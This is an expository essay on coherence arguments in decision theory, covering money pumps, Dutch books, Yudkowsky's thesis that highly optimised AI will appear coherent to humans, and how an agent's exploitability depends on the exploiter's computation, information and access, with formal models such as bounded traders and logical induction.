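# How arguments for AI coherence depend on who could exploit the incoherence

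## Coherence, exploitation and the claim that capable AI will look coherent

In decision theory, an agent (anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a program) is coherent if its beliefs and preferences can be described by one probability assignment and one utility function. The probability assignment gives every possible event a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1 when exactly one of a set of events must happen. The utility function gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's utility by its probability under that option and adding up the products.

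The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example with fruit in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose an agent values an apple at 1 unit, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to take its apple and flip a fair coin, giving it one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The offer is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 units and the apple only 1, so an expected-utility maximiser trades. The units are arbitrary, since doubling every value would leave every choice the same. A coherent agent can want anything, even plums above everything else. It also doesn't need to have a list of utilities in its head, as long as an outsider could write down a list that fits its choices.

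People who forecast the behaviour of advanced AI care about coherence because a coherent agent's choices follow from its goals and beliefs, which makes it comparatively easy to reason about before anyone has built it. Yudkowsky has a well-known argument that highly capable AI systems will look coherent to humans. Roughly, any inconsistency that a human could foresee would cause the system some loss, and whatever made the system so capable would already have removed that inconsistency. The argument depends on a link between inconsistency and loss, an idea much older than the debate about AI.

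### How incoherence turns into losses

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Yudkowsky's standard example, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. It will pay $50 for a taxi ride to whichever city it prefers to its current one. If it starts in Berkeley, three rides bring it back there $150 poorer, and it may then repeat the trip.

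Each ride was an improvement by the agent's own ranking, but if the agent had stayed home, it would have been in the same place with more money. This is true whichever city is best. No utility function fits these preferences either, because it would have to rank San Francisco above Berkeley, San Jose above San Francisco, and Berkeley above San Jose, so Berkeley's number would have to be higher than itself.

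Yudkowsky credits the argument to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) describes a traveller who drives in circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago, wasting time and energy with nobody else involved. He counts a system as exploited whenever it loses resources without a compensating benefit by its own values. The 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems* uses "exploited" more narrowly, only for cases where someone else gains from the agent's loss. The narrower usage is better here because it lets us ask who gains.

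Many pumps are less obvious than a circle of cities. Inconsistent exchange rates will do: in another of Arbital's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange, swaps the apples for 2 more oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. Preferences between gambles can go wrong too, as in the Allais paradox, a famous finding about human choices. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Write u for utility and set the utility of winning nothing at zero. Then the two preferences require:

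- u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million)
- 0.45 × u($5 million) > 0.5 × u($1 million)

Doubling both sides of the lower line gives 0.9 × u($5 million) > u($1 million), which contradicts the upper one.

To profit from this, an exploiter (whoever gains, or tries to gain, from an agent's incoherence) sets up a switch and a coin. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the agent gets a certain $1 million with the switch at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million with the switch at B. The switch starts at A. Before the flip, A gives the agent a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives it a 45% chance of $5 million. The agent prefers B, so it pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin then lands tails, the agent prefers the certain $1 million to the 90% chance of $5 million, so it pays another penny to move the switch back to A. It has spent two cents and the switch is where it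 started. If the coin lands heads, the agent has spent one cent and gets nothing, so in both cases it would have done better to leave the switch alone.

Dutch books do for beliefs what money pumps do for preferences. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together lose whatever happens. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) gives one that needs only two bets. Take an agent that puts the probability of rain today at 50% and the probability of no rain at 60%. It will regard both of these prices as fair:

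| Bet | Price | Pays if it rains | Pays if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| On rain | $0.50 | $1 | $0 |
| On no rain | $0.60 | $0 | $1 |

The agent pays $1.10 and gets back exactly $1, so it loses ten cents in any weather. If its two probabilities had added up to less than 1, the other party would have bought both bets from the agent instead of selling them.

The general result is the Dutch Book theorem. If betting prices violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a net loss (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*). In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse. Roughly, if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees such a loss. The word "coherent" comes from this literature, where the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used it for degrees of belief against which nobody can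 make a Dutch book.

A "sure loss" here means a loss in every possible outcome, provided that someone actually places and settles the bets. Coherent agents also lose money, through bad luck or by trading with people who know more than they do. But in the rain example, whoever sells the agent the two bets only needs to know its prices and doesn't need an opinion about the weather.

Omohundro argues that competition pushes agents towards rationality, in markets and in biological evolution, because adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take its money. But competition can only act on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. He predicts that an AI system that redesigns itself would consider every possible vulnerability and remove those it could without using too many resources, becoming an expected-utility maximiser in the limit. AI Impacts' *What do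 coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) reaches a weaker conclusion, that there will be some pressure towards coherence, but not that advanced systems must become fully coherent. Yudkowsky's version depends on what people will be able to notice, and he needed another concept to explain that.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

Yudkowsky wrote his articles on the subject for Arbital, an explanatory website that never became popular. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* dates the site's content to about 2015–2017 and records its later move to the forum LessWrong. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient "relative to you" within a domain if it never makes a real error there that you can systematically predict. The definition covers both estimates (epistemic efficiency) and actions (instrumental efficiency).

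Epistemic efficiency means that you cannot predict any directional bias in the agent's estimates. A superintelligent system's estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star may be far off, but you should not expect to know beforehand that it will be, say, 10% too high. Any reasoning that led you to expect the overestimate would also be available to the system, which could then correct for it. This assumes that the system can always learn a model of the world at least as accurate as yours.

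An agent is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. Yudkowsky's usual illustration is an imaginary AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. If someone predicts that it will follow plan X, and you can think of a plan Y that would yield more paperclips, you should expect it not to follow X. You can't conclude that it will choose Y, since it may have found something better than both. If it does follow X, then probably Y has a flaw you missed or X is better than it looked. This assumes that the agent searches at least as wide a space of plans as you do.

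Both forms require specifying an observer and a domain. Yudkowsky omits these qualifiers only for an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain, and he adds that such an agent would almost surely be superintelligent.

He models the epistemic form on the market in heavily traded shares. He writes that anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% moves in the prices of S&P 500 companies over a month is mistaken. Prices can be badly wrong and can correct sharply, but one doesn't find people who reliably predict the corrections. The usual explanation is that anyone who could would trade on the knowledge until the price had moved.

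Companies themselves, however, can persist in mistakes that many investors have recognised for years. A firm's share price commonly rises as soon as it fires its chief executive or abandons some other such mistake. The mistake lasted because the investors who saw it had no way to profit from correcting it. An observer may therefore be able to predict an error without being able to exploit it.

Yudkowsky used chess to illustrate the instrumental form of efficiency, because share prices don't choose strategies. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a chess engine from 1985 with one from 2015. A fairly strong amateur might beat the 1985 engine and notice quirks in its play, such as moving its queen more often than winning required. An ordinary player can find no such quirks in the 2015 engine. When it makes a strange move, the sensible conclusion is that the move has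 an advantage the player has missed.

Yudkowsky restricted the comparison to ordinary players and made an exception for grandmasters with hours to think. He judged that the programs of the mid-2010s, though already far stronger than any human, were not yet so good that every apparent mistake had to be a good move. That judgement is now about a decade old. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts the rating of the engine Stockfish at around 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player in history. The Spectator's *Man and machine* reports that a version of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, 14–2 in online blitz games that it started without one of its knights.

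The handicaps have since grown. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that no human who started with an extra rook won with a move accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) offers a prize to the first titled player who wins at least ten three-minute games, and more than they lose, against a bot that starts without its two knights. The organiser expects that winning the prize will probably take a player of roughly world-elite strength.

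So a grandmaster today, at least in fast games, is probably in much the same position as Yudkowsky's ordinary player. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns playing strength, whereas the definition concerns predictable errors. As an example of how machines can still improve, The Spectator also prints a position that Stockfish rated as essentially a certain win for White. And Yudkowsky's claim about the 2015 engine was limited to a player looking for flaws "without machine assistance", so it doesn't cover a player with a second engine running on a laptop.

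### The thesis and its observer

Yudkowsky argues in "Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent" that incoherence shows up as behaviour that leaves an agent plainly worse off, and that strong and general enough optimisation (training, redesign by programmers, the agent's changes to itself) will remove such behaviour wherever a better alternative takes little computation to find. Any violation simple enough for humans to predict meets this condition, so humans should not expect to be able to point, in advance, to a significant coherence violation in a highly optimised agent. He does not claim that advanced AI will be perfectly coherent, which would take more computation than any real agent has.

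Arbital's article admits several loopholes, including incoherences that do the agent no harm, but even if none of them applies, its conclusion is limited to how such agents will look "from our perspective", just as efficiency is defined "relative to you". Yudkowsky acknowledges this in the 2017 introduction, where he allows that a machine intelligence might in some sense be going in circles because avoiding them is too hard to compute, and remarks that "we won't see that either with our tiny human brains".

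Looking coherent to humans may be good enough for a person trying to predict what an AI system will do, since circular preferences that nobody can see make no difference to the prediction. They could still affect the system. If finding a violation takes more computation than humans can use, the thesis gives no reason to think that anyone has removed it, and another AI system might find and exploit it. Conditions unlike any in the system's training might also bring out a harmful inconsistency, even with no adversary present.

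## What it means to be exploitable by a particular exploiter

An agent with circular preferences over three cities loses money only if somebody sells it the rides. The seller has to discover the circle, be in a position to offer the rides, and want the money. So "exploitable" describes a relation between two parties. An agent A is exploitable by an exploiter E, with loss at least L, if E can find and carry out a strategy that turns A's incoherence into a loss of at least L by A's own values, and E has a reason to do so. If finding the strategy takes luck, the statement also needs a probability. Four facts about E matter:

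- Computation: how much calculation E can do before and during the trades.
- Information: what E knows about A and about the world.
- Access: which offers E can make, how many, whether A may refuse them, and whether E can test copies of A first.
- Motive: usually profit, although an enemy may want the loss for its own sake.

The bookmaker's motive determines whether an incoherent agent loses or gains money. The agent in the rain example lost ten cents to someone who sold it both bets. A generous bookmaker could instead buy both bets from it at the same prices, paying $1.10 and getting $1 back, so the agent would gain ten cents whether or not it rains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Alan Hájek calls this second arrangement a "Czech Book".

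Exploitation depends just as much on the exploiter's access to the agent. An incoherent agent that is free to refuse bets can always avoid the sure loss. It may also accept either of two bets alone but not both together. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus and would risk $2 on either bet, but not all $4. He loses that protection if he must state his odds and let an opponent choose the size and direction of every bet.

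The size of L also depends on what the exploiter may do. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) describes a shopper who buys one unit of good 1 and two of good 2 when their prices are $1 and $2. When the prices are $2 and $1, the shopper buys two of good 1 and one of good 2. Each basket costs $5 on the day the shopper buys it but would have cost $4 on the other day. A trader who knows the shopper's plans can sell the shopper the chosen basket for $5 each day and buy the other basket for $4. After two days the trader has made $2 and has no goods left over. The paper measures the shopper's irrationality by the most money a trader could extract through any such rearrangement of purchases over the whole period. Earlier measures, which allowed the trader fewer kinds of exchange, gave lower figures for the same shopper.

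### Five different states

People use "exploitable" for several conditions that can come apart:

- Incoherent: no single probability assignment and utility function fits A's beliefs and preferences.
- Exploitable in principle: an exploiter with unlimited computation, full knowledge of A's beliefs and preferences, and the power to make every possible offer could cause A a sure loss.
- Exploitable by E: E could cause A a loss with the abilities, access and motive that E really has.
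- Predictable by E: E can tell in advance what mistake A will make.
- Actually exploited: E has done it.

If an exploiter E has exploited an agent A, then A was exploitable by E, and A is incoherent. But an incoherent agent isn't always exploitable by E, or by anyone. Suppose an agent would rather have been born in 1700 than in 1600, in 1800 than in 1700, and in 1600 than in 1800. These preferences are circular, and so incoherent, but nobody can exploit them even in principle, because nobody can sell the agent a different date of birth. An agent with circular preferences over three cities is exploitable in principle, because someone could sell it rides from each city to the next. If no taxi serves those cities, the preferences do no harm as long as nobody starts a taxi firm and the agent can't make the trips by itself.

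In Yudkowsky's example, investors can see that a chief executive is making a mistake but can't profit from it, so the company is predictable but not exploitable by them. A bidder rich enough to buy the company and dismiss the chief executive might well make money from the same mistake.

Someone can also exploit a flaw without having predicted it. For example, a person could send thousands of random offers to an automated purchasing system until one makes it pay twice for the same item, without knowing beforehand which offer would work or why. Unless the flaw is repaired, the sender can then predict it and repeat the offer. Efficiency relative to an observer concerns errors that the observer can predict in advance, so a system might be efficient relative to all humans and still lose money to a human who is free to experiment.

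### What a larger search budget does

Suppose an agent responds sensibly to 9,999 out of every 10,000 offers, but the remaining offer starts a cycle of trades that loses it $50. The exploiter doesn't know which offer that is, so it tries offers at random. Its chance of finding the trigger within n independent tries is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. If it finds the trigger, it repeats that offer 1,000 times.

| Tries allowed | Chance of finding the trigger | Average loss from the 1,000 repetitions |
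|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | about $500 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | about $4,800 |
| 10,000 | 63% | about $31,600 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | about $50,000 |

An exploiter with 100 tries fails to find the trigger for the agent's flaw 99% of the time, and could then honestly report that the agent seemed coherent. An exploiter with 100,000 tries almost always finds it, and using it 1,000 times costs the agent $50,000. If the agent instead receives 1,000 random offers from people who aren't looking for a weakness, it loses $5 on average, since each offer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing it $50. The loss is 10,000 times larger when someone chooses the offers, even though the flaw and the number of offers are the same.

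Whether the search is profitable depends on what it costs and on what the agent does afterwards. Finding the trigger takes 10,000 tries on average. If the exploiter can then repeat the exploit 1,000 times, it makes money as long as each try costs less than $5. If the agent corrects itself after the first loss, the total gain falls to $50, and each try has to cost less than half a cent. An exploiter that can search on a private copy of the agent gives the agent no warning, so the agent's owner may see nothing wrong until the 1,000 losses have begun.

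An exploiter that knows more about the trigger can succeed with fewer tries. If it learns that the trigger is one of 100 particular offers, it is certain to succeed by making each of them once. The number of tries is therefore a poor measure of an exploiter's strength unless we also know which offers it is choosing from.

### Exploiting incoherence or just knowing more

Some reliable ways to take an agent's money don't depend on the agent being incoherent. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, gives the example of Betty, who knows that someone has tossed a fair coin but hasn't seen how it landed. She considers 50p a fair price for a bet that pays £1 on heads. A bookmaker who has seen the coin, and who offers her the bet only when it shows tails, will win every time. Betty's beliefs are coherent, but she loses because she knows less than the bookmaker.

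Knowing what an agent will believe later is just as profitable. Suppose someone thinks in the morning that a cricket match has a 50% chance of being cancelled, and at lunch thinks the chance is 75%, perhaps only because they noticed some dark clouds. A bookmaker who foresaw the change could pay them 50p in the morning for a bet that pays £1 if the match is cancelled, then sell it back to them for 75p at lunch. The bookmaker makes 25p whether or not the match is cancelled.

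To isolate incoherence, Mahtani imagines a bookmaker who sees only a spreadsheet of the agent's present beliefs, with claims in one column and their probabilities in the next. If the bookmaker can work out a sure loss from the spreadsheet alone, the fault would seem to be in the beliefs. But Mahtani argues that even this bookmaker has too much information, because a coherent person may be unsure exactly how confident she is about something, and the bookmaker can read the answer off the spreadsheet and bet against her on it. Mahtani therefore also hides the meaning of every word except logical terms such as "not" and "all". The bookmaker can still exploit the agent in the rain example, since anyone who sees 50% beside a claim and 60% beside its negation can profit without knowing what the claim is about.

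The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed that a Dutch book counts against an agent only if the bookmaker doesn't need to know more than the agent does, a condition that is easier to apply. He used it on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes.

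Bradley and Leitgeb's *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* describes the bets a bookmaker can make against Sleeping Beauty if her credence in heads stays at 1/2. She bets £15 on tails on Sunday and £10 on heads each time she wakes, all at even odds.

| Coin | Sunday bet | Monday bet | Tuesday bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −£15 | +£10 | none | −£5 |
| Tails | +£15 | −£10 | −£10 | −£5 |

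The bookmaker can sleep, wake and forget on the same schedule as Beauty, so it never needs to know more than she does. There is also a Dutch book against a Beauty who switches to 1/3, but it requires the bookmaker to know what day it is when she wakes. Hitchcock dismissed that book for this reason and concluded that 1/3 is the right answer.

Bradley and Leitgeb accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion. The Tuesday bet on heads is offered only if the coin landed tails, so it always loses. They compare this to a bet in which, without your knowledge, all the money is counterfeit whenever the coin has landed heads. You shouldn't bet on heads, because you could lose real money but win only fake money, yet you have no reason to doubt that heads had a 50% chance. Here the loss comes from how the bookmaker arranges the bets, which requires no extra information.

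A bookmaker with no special knowledge can also profit from an agent that reasonably expects its judgment to get worse. Mahtani's example is Delia, who is 70% confident that kebabs are healthy and thinks she may get drunk and be 90% confident by 10pm. Early in the evening she sells the bookmaker a bet on the claim for 70p, which is cancelled if her confidence doesn't rise to 90%. If it does rise, she buys the bet back for 90p. A small side bet leaves her 4p down overall whether or not her confidence rises. Mahtani considers Delia coherent at the start of the evening, since she is right not to trust her drunken self. So equal information is at best necessary, not sufficient, for a Dutch book to show incoherence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia treats it only as a necessary condition.

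An exploiter with more computing power is a harder case. A comment under the LessWrong essay *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* describes a Dutch book that is easy to write down but hard to recognise. In a version where the agent is the seller, the agent sells n bets for $1 each. Each bet pays n + 1 dollars if three particular statements have a given pattern of truth and falsity, for example if the first and third are true and the second is false. A customer who buys every bet pays n dollars and gets back at least n + 1 dollars if any of the patterns holds. The agent is therefore sure to lose money exactly when at least one pattern must hold, however the facts turn out. When there are many statements, no known method checks this quickly in every case. A customer with a powerful computer might discover that the loss is certain, while the agent sees only a list of long-shot bets.

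Whether this bookmaker breaks Hitchcock's condition depends on what the condition is meant to establish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, an agent that fails to recognise a complicated logical truth is arguably not being unreasonable. So if the condition is meant to establish unreasonableness, the bookmaker arguably breaks it by using knowledge that the agent lacks. If it is meant to establish inconsistency, he doesn't, because whether beliefs are consistent doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The second reading is better for asking who could exploit an AI system. The bookmaker starts with the agent's own prices and adds only deduction, so the loss comes from the agent's incoherence, unlike Betty's loss on a coin that she hadn't seen. If exploiting the agent takes computation that it lacks, the agent is less blameworthy but still exploitable, though only by a bookmaker with enough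 computation. Theorists have built formal models of traders with limited computation.

### Dutch books as a way to display inconsistency

Many philosophers think that the bookmaker was never essential. Frank Ramsey, whose 1926 essay originated the argument, wrote that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on how the options were presented. In the rain example, the agent will pay $1.10 for two bets that together guarantee $1, although it would presumably pay only $1 for a dollar. Brian Skyrms reads Ramsey as using the bookmaker merely to dramatise this inconsistency.

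Christensen (1996) tries to make the argument without relying on betting behaviour. Suppose someone is more confident that it will rain than that it will either rain or snow. On his account, these degrees of belief support certain bets as fair, whether or not the person ever bets, and the Dutch Book theorem shows that the bets can't all be fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that beliefs don't support any bet without preferences about the prizes. Christensen's later version considers a "simple agent" that cares only about money, and argues that the same beliefs must be defective in anyone who holds them. The encyclopedia replies that the simple agent's fault might lie in the combination of its beliefs and preferences. It finds a more modest version defensible, in which incoherence is a defect in how an agent evaluates its options, given substantial assumptions about how beliefs guide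 choices.

On this reading, the norm of coherence doesn't depend on who is betting. A hermit who never trades is as incoherent as a stockbroker with the same beliefs. But forecasts of what will happen to them should differ, because only the stockbroker meets people who might profit from the incoherence. The norm also doesn't imply that an agent will try to satisfy it. According to the encyclopedia, for most agents, trying to remove inconsistencies that come from missing some complex logical truth would be hopeless and counterproductive. Someone who expects an AI system to remove an inconsistency therefore needs a further reason, such as a likely loss that outweighs the effort of finding and fixing it.

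### Why exploiters don't form a single ranking

One exploiter is at least as strong as another if it has at least as much computation, information, access and motive, because it can then copy whatever the other does. Most pairs of exploiters don't meet this condition, so we can't generally rank exploiters from weak to strong and ask how far up the ranking an agent is safe.

Two exploiters may each be likely to find a flaw that the other would probably miss, in which case neither is stronger overall. Suppose an agent has two flaws. One offer in 10,000 triggers the first, and nobody knows which. One offer in a billion triggers the second, but an engineer's internal memo explains how to trigger it. An outsider who can make 100,000 random offers will almost always find the first flaw and has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the second. An insider who has read the memo but can make only ten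 offers can trigger the second flaw with one of them, and has about a 0.1% chance of finding the first with the other nine.

More knowledge can also add nothing to an exploiter's gains. Lanier and colleagues compare a trader who foresees every price and purchase with one who knows only how often each price and each basket of goods occurs. When prices and purchases follow a stable random pattern, the two traders' average gains per period become equal in the long run. Against Betty and her coin, however, perfect foresight would greatly increase the trader's gains.

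Economists who study trade among several parties haven't settled on a single definition of a money pump. In *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, Hellman and Pintér (2024) find one natural definition for a single player, based on an outsider with no private information. For several players, they distinguish three versions and conclude that the choice among them depends on the modeller's purpose.

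The human benchmark judges an AI system by whether humans can predict or exploit its violations. Replacing the humans with machines would not simply make the test stricter. Machines have found flaws that human experts missed, but a person who knows an agent's history or its owners may find flaws that a fast search would not. A comment beneath Arbital's article on efficiency makes a similar point, that being efficient relative to someone roughly means being smarter than them in every way, while people usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in only some ways. People with computers can do everything they could do without them and more, so anyone who claims that humans cannot exploit a system should say whether those humans may use computers.

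## Formal theories of limited exploiters

Suppose that A, B and C are statements, each either true or false, and an agent gives a probability of 0.9 to each of these claims:

- A and B differ (one is true and the other is false).
- B and C differ.
- A and C differ.

A contract on a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and the agent will buy or sell one for 90 cents. A trader limited to two of the contracts can't make a sure profit. For example, "A and B differ" and "B and C differ" can both be true, both can be false, or either can be true without the other, so any two probabilities for them are coherent. The same is true of the other pairs.

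But the three claims can't all be true. If A differs from B and B differs from C, then A and C are the same. A trader who can use three contracts sells all of them to the agent for $2.70:

| A, B and C | True claims | Trader pays out | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | $0 | $2.70 |
| One differs from the other two | 2 | $2 | $0.70 |

The agent is coherent relative to traders with two contracts, but traders with three can make at least 70 cents from it whatever happens.

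A longer ring of claims hides the inconsistency from traders with more contracts. With five statements, the claims are that A and B differ, B and C differ, C and D differ, D and E differ, and E and A differ. At most four of these can be true, but any four of them can be true or false in every combination, so a trader needs all five contracts. If the agent gives 0.9 to every claim in the ring, the results are:

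| Claims in the ring | Most that can be true | Trader receives | Sure profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | $2.70 | $0.70 |
| 5 | 4 | $4.50 | $0.50 |
| 7 | 6 | $6.30 | $0.30 |
| 9 | 8 | $8.10 | $0.10 |
| 11 | 10 | $9.90 | none |

A trader who can use only eight contracts cannot exploit a ring of nine claims, and a trader who can use nine gains less from it than from a shorter ring. An agent that gives each claim a probability of 0.99 can lose on a ring of up to 99 claims.

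### A ladder of traders

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) generalises this to a hierarchy of traders. A trader at level k can bet on at most k propositions at once, and some rule of inference must connect them. At level 2, a trader can bet on a claim and its negation, like the bookmaker in the rain example, and at level 3, on two claims and the claim that both are true. A portfolio is a list of contracts to buy and sell, and its guaranteed profit is what it earns in the trader's worst outcome. The agent's exploitability at level k is the largest guaranteed profit that a trader at that level can make with a total of one share. The three-claims agent scores 0 at level 2 and about 0.23 at level 3, since the trader makes 70 cents on three shares.

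Exploitability can't fall as k, the maximum number of contracts a trader may use, rises, because a trader who may use three contracts can always use only two. Unlike exploiters in general, these traders form a single ranking, because they differ only in how many contracts they may use. When k equals the total number of propositions, an exploitability of zero means that the agent is fully coherent.

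For any fixed k, exploitability can be calculated in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of propositions. With 1,000 propositions, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples to check, and each needs only a small calculation. But the power rises with k, and the same 1,000 propositions form about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten.

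Checking whether an agent's probabilities are fully coherent is NP-complete. If they are coherent, some short list of possible outcomes, with a weight for each, reproduces them, and anyone who has the list can quickly verify this. But no known method can find such a list, or show that none exists, in polynomial time in every case. Such a method would also solve many other hard problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

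Dragonevskiy concludes that any agent with limited computation, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some level of the ladder. This doesn't follow, because the NP-completeness result is about checking probabilities that someone else has supplied, in the hardest cases, whereas an agent chooses its own. Suppose an agent decides arbitrarily which basic statements are true, works out every compound statement from those, and assigns probability 1 to the true statements and 0 to the rest. It would be perfectly coherent after very little computation, but often wrong. As Dragonevskiy acknowledges, traders who rely only on logic can't exploit a coherent flat-earther. An agent needs much more computation for its probabilities to be coherent and also reflect the evidence.

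The paper is a single-author preprint that has had no outside peer review. Dragonevskiy credits most of the mathematics to earlier work, including the link between sure profit and distance from coherence, which comes from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) and De Bona and Finger (2015). He claims as new the match between limited traders and the levels of a hierarchy that mathematicians already knew. The ladder doesn't depend on the paper's experiments with language models or on its theorem about their training objective.

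### Degrees of incoherence

A Dutch book shows that an agent is incoherent, but not how incoherent it is. As *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out, multiplying every stake by the same number can make the loss arbitrarily large. The three-claims agent loses at least 70 cents on one set of contracts and at least $700,000 on a million sets. Any measure of the degree of incoherence must therefore limit the stakes.

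Dragonevskiy limits the trader to one share in total, which the trader may divide among the contracts. The largest guaranteed profit then equals the distance from the agent's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change to any single probability. Coherent probabilities for the three claims can't add up to more than 2, so the nearest set gives each claim 2/3. Each probability changes by 0.9 − 2/3, or about 0.23, which is also the trader's guaranteed profit.

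If the trader may instead trade up to one share of every contract, the guaranteed profit is 70 cents, which equals the smallest total change in the probabilities that restores coherence. The agent could lower all three probabilities to 2/3, or lower just one of them to 0.2. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) also defines the degree of inconsistency by the smallest changes that make a set of stated probabilities consistent.

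The choice of limit can reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose a second agent's only mistake is to give a contradiction a probability of 0.3. A trader can make a sure 30 cents by selling it one contract on the contradiction. If the trader is limited to one share in total, the second agent is more exploitable than the three-claims agent (0.30 against 0.23). If the limit is one share of each contract, the second agent is less exploitable (0.30 against 0.70). So we may not be able to say which agent is more incoherent until we specify what the exploiter is allowed to do.

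Incoherence also makes an agent less accurate, even if nobody trades with it. A common way to score probabilities is to add up the squared differences between each probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so that lower scores are better. The three-claims agent scores 0.83 if two claims are true and 2.43 if none are. If it gave each claim a probability of 2/3, it would score 0.67 and 1.33 in those cases. Dragonevskiy extends a 2009 result by Predd and colleagues to show that an agent that fails the test at some level can improve its score in every possible outcome by moving to the nearest probabilities that pass. An agent therefore benefits from removing simple inconsistencies even if it never becomes fully coherent.

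### Logical induction

The ladder limits how many contracts a trader can combine, but one can also limit how much a trader can compute. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a fully coherent agent must be certain of it. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit can sensibly give the claim a 10% probability, but it will lose money to any trader who has calculated it. An agent would have to know every logical truth to avoid all such losses.

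In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues propose a test that a computable agent can pass. Every day the agent posts prices between $0 and $1 for shares in logical sentences, such as "Goldbach's conjecture is true". A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A slow process publishes more and more theorems over time. The agent is a "logical inductor" if no trader in a certain class exploits it.

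The class contains every trader that can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, so each trader has somewhat more time to compute every day. Traders see all prices up to and including the current day's, at which they can buy or sell. But their orders must change continuously as prices change, because of paradoxical sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If its price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and worth $1. Otherwise it is false and worth nothing. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore profit at any price. If its orders have to change continuously, there must be some price at which it neither buys nor sells, and so makes no profit.

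Here, a trader exploits the agent if its gains can grow without limit while its losses can never exceed some fixed amount. In calculating these gains and losses, the trader's shares may have any value consistent with the theorems published so far. Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked no more than $5, and every share it buys earns it 50 cents.

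The trader doesn't need the sentences to have proofs. Suppose at least one of two sentences must be true, although nobody can prove either, and the agent prices them at 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each together cost $5 and are worth at least $10. A trader who can keep repeating this purchase exploits the agent.

This test is much more lenient than a ban on sure losses. A trader that takes $1 million from the agent and then never profits again has not exploited it. The three-claims agent could keep its prices unchanged for a million days, lose $700,000 to someone who sells it one set of contracts a day, and still be a logical inductor if its later prices were good enough.

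Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors' prices nevertheless become fully coherent in the limit, and that inductors can learn patterns long before proofs appear. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take vastly longer to run on each new input. On day n, the inductor prices the claim that the nth output will be 0, 1 or 2. This price must approach $1 as n grows, even if running the program to confirm the claim would take centuries. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever the price was too low, wait for the proof, and repeat this for ever.

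No general method can calculate how long the learning will take. Suppose we could calculate, for every provable sentence, a date after which its price would stay above 99 cents, another for 99.9 cents, and so on. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can do this for arithmetic.

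The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct avoids exploitation by simulating the traders who might exploit it. It lists all the traders in the class, includes one more in its calculations each day, and limits how much each can lose. It then combines them into a single trader and searches for prices at which that trader would gain almost nothing. If any trader on the list could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too. Garrabrant and colleagues don't specify the running time, because it depends on the order of the list, but they call it "abysmal".

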